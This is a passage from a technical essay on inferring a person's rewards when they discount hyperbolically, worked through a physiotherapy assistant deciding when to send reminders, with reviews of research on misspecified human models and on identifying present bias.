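*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It does prove that a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have very different rewards from those the program infers. But the proof requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the program happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

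Their positive result gives an upper limit for the error. It requires that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best, and that the logarithm of the probability of each choice is a strongly concave function of the unknown rewards. The second condition means that this function curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, both for the real person and in the model. The expected squared error in the rewards is then at most 2/c times the mismatch between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true rewards. (The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the states that the person visits.)

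This argument assumes plenty of data. With the true rewards, the model fits the data worse than a perfect model would, by an amount equal to the mismatch. Other rewards can improve the fit by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, rewards at a distance e from the best-fitting ones fit worse by at least ce²/2. If the true rewards are at that distance, ce²/2 can't exceed the mismatch, so they can't be far from the best-fitting ones unless the mismatch is large or c is small.

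In the television example, a higher reward for recovery always makes the person more likely to choose it, so the concavity condition nearly holds. But if the person's choices are almost certain, a small change in the reward hardly affects them. The curvature is then close to zero, so the limit allows very large errors.

Hong and colleagues also show that the mismatch from a wrong exponential factor is at most proportional to the difference between that factor and the correct one. This limit is loose too. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it allows a mismatch of 20, which is what would result if the model gave a probability of two in a billion to something the person always does.

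Their experiments are more reassuring than these limits. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could go to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, much like the choice between recovery and television. The program inferred the value of the goal while assuming too high a discount factor. Small mismatches in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. However, the simulated people discounted exponentially, so they never reversed their preferences, and the program had to infer only one number.

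A bias can help reward inference if the program accounts for it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead tries to overtake if they care enough about speed, so their behaviour reveals more. Observing the seven-step driver barely reduced the program's uncertainty about which of four sets of rewards was correct, while observing the three-step driver reduced it by about half.

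The same thing happens in the television example. Someone who doesn't discount chooses recovery in both states whenever it is worth more than 0.4, so the assistant can't infer an upper limit on its value from their choices. If the assistant knows the hyperbolic person's k, it can infer an upper limit of 1.6 from their lapse in the near state.

If a program wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. When Chan and colleagues simulated people who looked only a few steps ahead, a program that modelled them as having a low discount factor did much better than one that assumed they made only random errors. This supports using an exponential model with a low discount factor over a model with no impatience.

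Chan and colleagues' simulations don't support using the exponential model for people whose preferences reverse. Their formula for hyperbolic discounting gives a reward R at a delay of t steps the value R/(1 + kRt). The reciprocal of this value is 1/R + kt, so adding the same delay to two rewards adds the same amount to both reciprocals and never changes which reward has the higher value. The simulated people therefore wouldn't reverse their preferences, for example by setting out for recovery and then stopping for television.

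### Telling impatience from a low value

If the assistant sees only the near state, it can't tell whether the person is impatient or doesn't care much about recovery. Someone who values recovery at 1 and has a k of 1 chooses television in that state, and so does someone who values recovery at 0.3 and doesn't discount at all. A reminder could help the impatient person but would only annoy someone who prefers television anyway.

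The assistant can tell these two people apart in the far state, because the impatient one now chooses recovery and the other still chooses television. It couldn't if the impatient person discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.5, because they would choose television in both states. The assistant would then have to change the delay between the two rewards. If recovery came only one step after television, the impatient person would value it at 0.5 and choose it, while the other would still choose television.

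With choices at several delays, the assistant can estimate both R and k. Suppose it learns how attractive an immediate distraction has to be before the person gives in. For a hyperbolic discounter, that threshold is R/(1 + kt) when recovery is t steps away, so its reciprocal is 1/R + (k/R)t, a straight line in t. If the threshold is 0.5 at a delay of 1 and 0.25 at a delay of 3, the reciprocals are 2 and 4. The line rises by 1 per step and equals 1 at t = 0, so R and k are both 1.

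An exponential curve also fits these two thresholds, with a factor of 0.71 and a reward of 0.71. Measuring the threshold at a third delay shows which curve is right. At a delay of 7, the hyperbolic model predicts a threshold of 0.125 and the exponential model predicts 0.063. Noise would make all these thresholds less precise, but choices at several delays provide information that repeated choices at a single delay cannot.

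This method assumes that recovery is worth the same wherever the person stands. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show why such assumptions matter. They study sophisticated people who discount in the β–δ form, and they fix the reward of one action at zero. If the other rewards can differ freely between states and periods, for every β and δ there are rewards that fit the observed choices perfectly. An exponential model (β = 1) could therefore explain the lapse in the television example by assuming that television is more enjoyable in the near state.

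Economists deal with this by finding situations that differ in their future consequences but not in their immediate rewards. For example, two patients might face equally tedious exercises that are more effective for one of them. If they make different choices, the difference must come from how they value the future. Abbring and colleagues show that two such comparisons usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ, each with its own set of rewards.

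In practice, β and δ are hard to estimate separately, although their product, the weight on a reward one step away, is easy to estimate. A β of 0.7 with a δ of 0.9 gives the same one-step weight, 0.63, as a β of 0.9 with a δ of 0.7. Only more distant rewards can distinguish the two pairs, and in the data the two parameters have largely interchangeable effects. Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who are willing to restrict their own later choices. For the physiotherapy assistant, this could mean observing the same person both early and late in recovery, or offering to lock the television before they are tempted. Someone who gives something up to get the lock is probably sophisticated, but a refusal is weak evidence either way.

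A more ambitious approach is to learn the person's biases from data along with their rewards, without specifying the biases in advance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses two obstacles. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if a program looks for the simplest combination of rewards and biases that explains a single set of behaviour, some useless combinations always do well by that standard. Shah and colleagues tried learning the biases and the rewards in two separate steps in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties. Evans and colleagues avoid the first obstacle by considering only a few kinds of bias that psychologists have described. A designer who does this needs to be fairly confident that the list includes the biases that matter.

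### Testing instead of watching

An assistant that can act doesn't have to wait for informative choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. In the study, users repeatedly choose between options that succeed or fail, and the system observes only their choices.

If the bias is a fixed distortion of what users perceive, the system can't do better than guessing, however long it watches them. For example, if a user fails to notice a fifth of all successes, an option that succeeds half the time seems to them to succeed 40 per cent of the time. They then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does succeed 40 per cent of the time.

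The system can identify confirmation bias, in which users discount evidence against what they already believe, by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for a user who overlooks successes, since that user perceives failures correctly.

These theorems are only an analogy here because they concern beliefs about outcomes, not discounting. The negative theorem doesn't directly apply to discounting, because choices at different delays can show whether a person discounts hyperbolically or exponentially without any intervention. The physiotherapy assistant also shouldn't make someone's exercises fail in order to learn about that person, but it can already use its reminders as a much gentler test.

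In the near state, the earlier reminder that lowers k from 1 to 0.4 leads the person who values recovery at 1 to pass the television. The person who values recovery at 0.3 still chooses television, as they would after any reminder that affects only patience. A successful reminder is therefore evidence that the person was impatient and wants to recover. A failed reminder is harder to interpret, because it may have been too weak. The random reminders that Moore and colleagues' assistants send to explore the task could also provide this evidence.

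The test assumes that a reminder changes only the person's patience. If a vivid picture of recovery also makes recovery seem more valuable, a successful reminder no longer shows how much the person valued recovery before. The assistant could check by asking the person later, when neither television nor a reminder is influencing them, whether they are glad it intervened.

### Whether a well-chosen factor is enough

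Moore and colleagues suggest that an exponential model with a well-chosen factor might be good enough for reward inference too. Such factors exist in the television example, where any factor between 0.63 and 0.855 gives an estimate within the hyperbolic range of 0.64 to 1.6, and a factor of 0.737 gives exactly 1. The factors 0.63 and 0.855 are the ones that match the person in the near and far states.

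Choosing a single factor is difficult without already knowing the answer. The safe factor is outside the range because it makes the person look too impatient, so the assistant overestimates what recovery is worth. This error grows quickly with distance. If a person with k = 1 chooses television now over recovery in 30 steps, the hyperbolic model implies that recovery is worth at most 12.4, while the safe factor allows a value of about 430 million.

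Estimating rewards with the safe factor can also remove its protection against missed interventions, which depends on the model undervaluing recovery in the near state. If the assistant has inferred from the far choice that recovery is worth at least 3.2, it values recovery in the near state at 0.4 or more, instead of 0.125. It then predicts that the person will walk past the television, so it stays silent. The guarantee therefore holds only if the rewards come from another source, such as a conversation with the person.

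The suggestion is more convincing when the assistant needs to know only which of the two rewards is larger. In the far state, the person chooses recovery even though it comes later than television. Under any model in which delay makes rewards less attractive, recovery must then be worth more than television's 0.4, whatever the discount factor. An exponential model gets this question wrong only if it treats the far choice as noise. To decide whether someone wants to recover at all, the assistant could therefore rely on choices the person makes well ahead of temptation.

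The exponential model has few advantages if the assistant needs to know how much the person wants to recover. In a task with two end states, the hyperbolic estimate takes one comparison per observed choice and doesn't need the Bellman equation. Moore and colleagues' simulations don't show which model estimates rewards more accurately, because they measure how well assistants time their reminders. A designer could use the hyperbolic model to estimate the person's rewards and the safe factor to decide when to send reminders.
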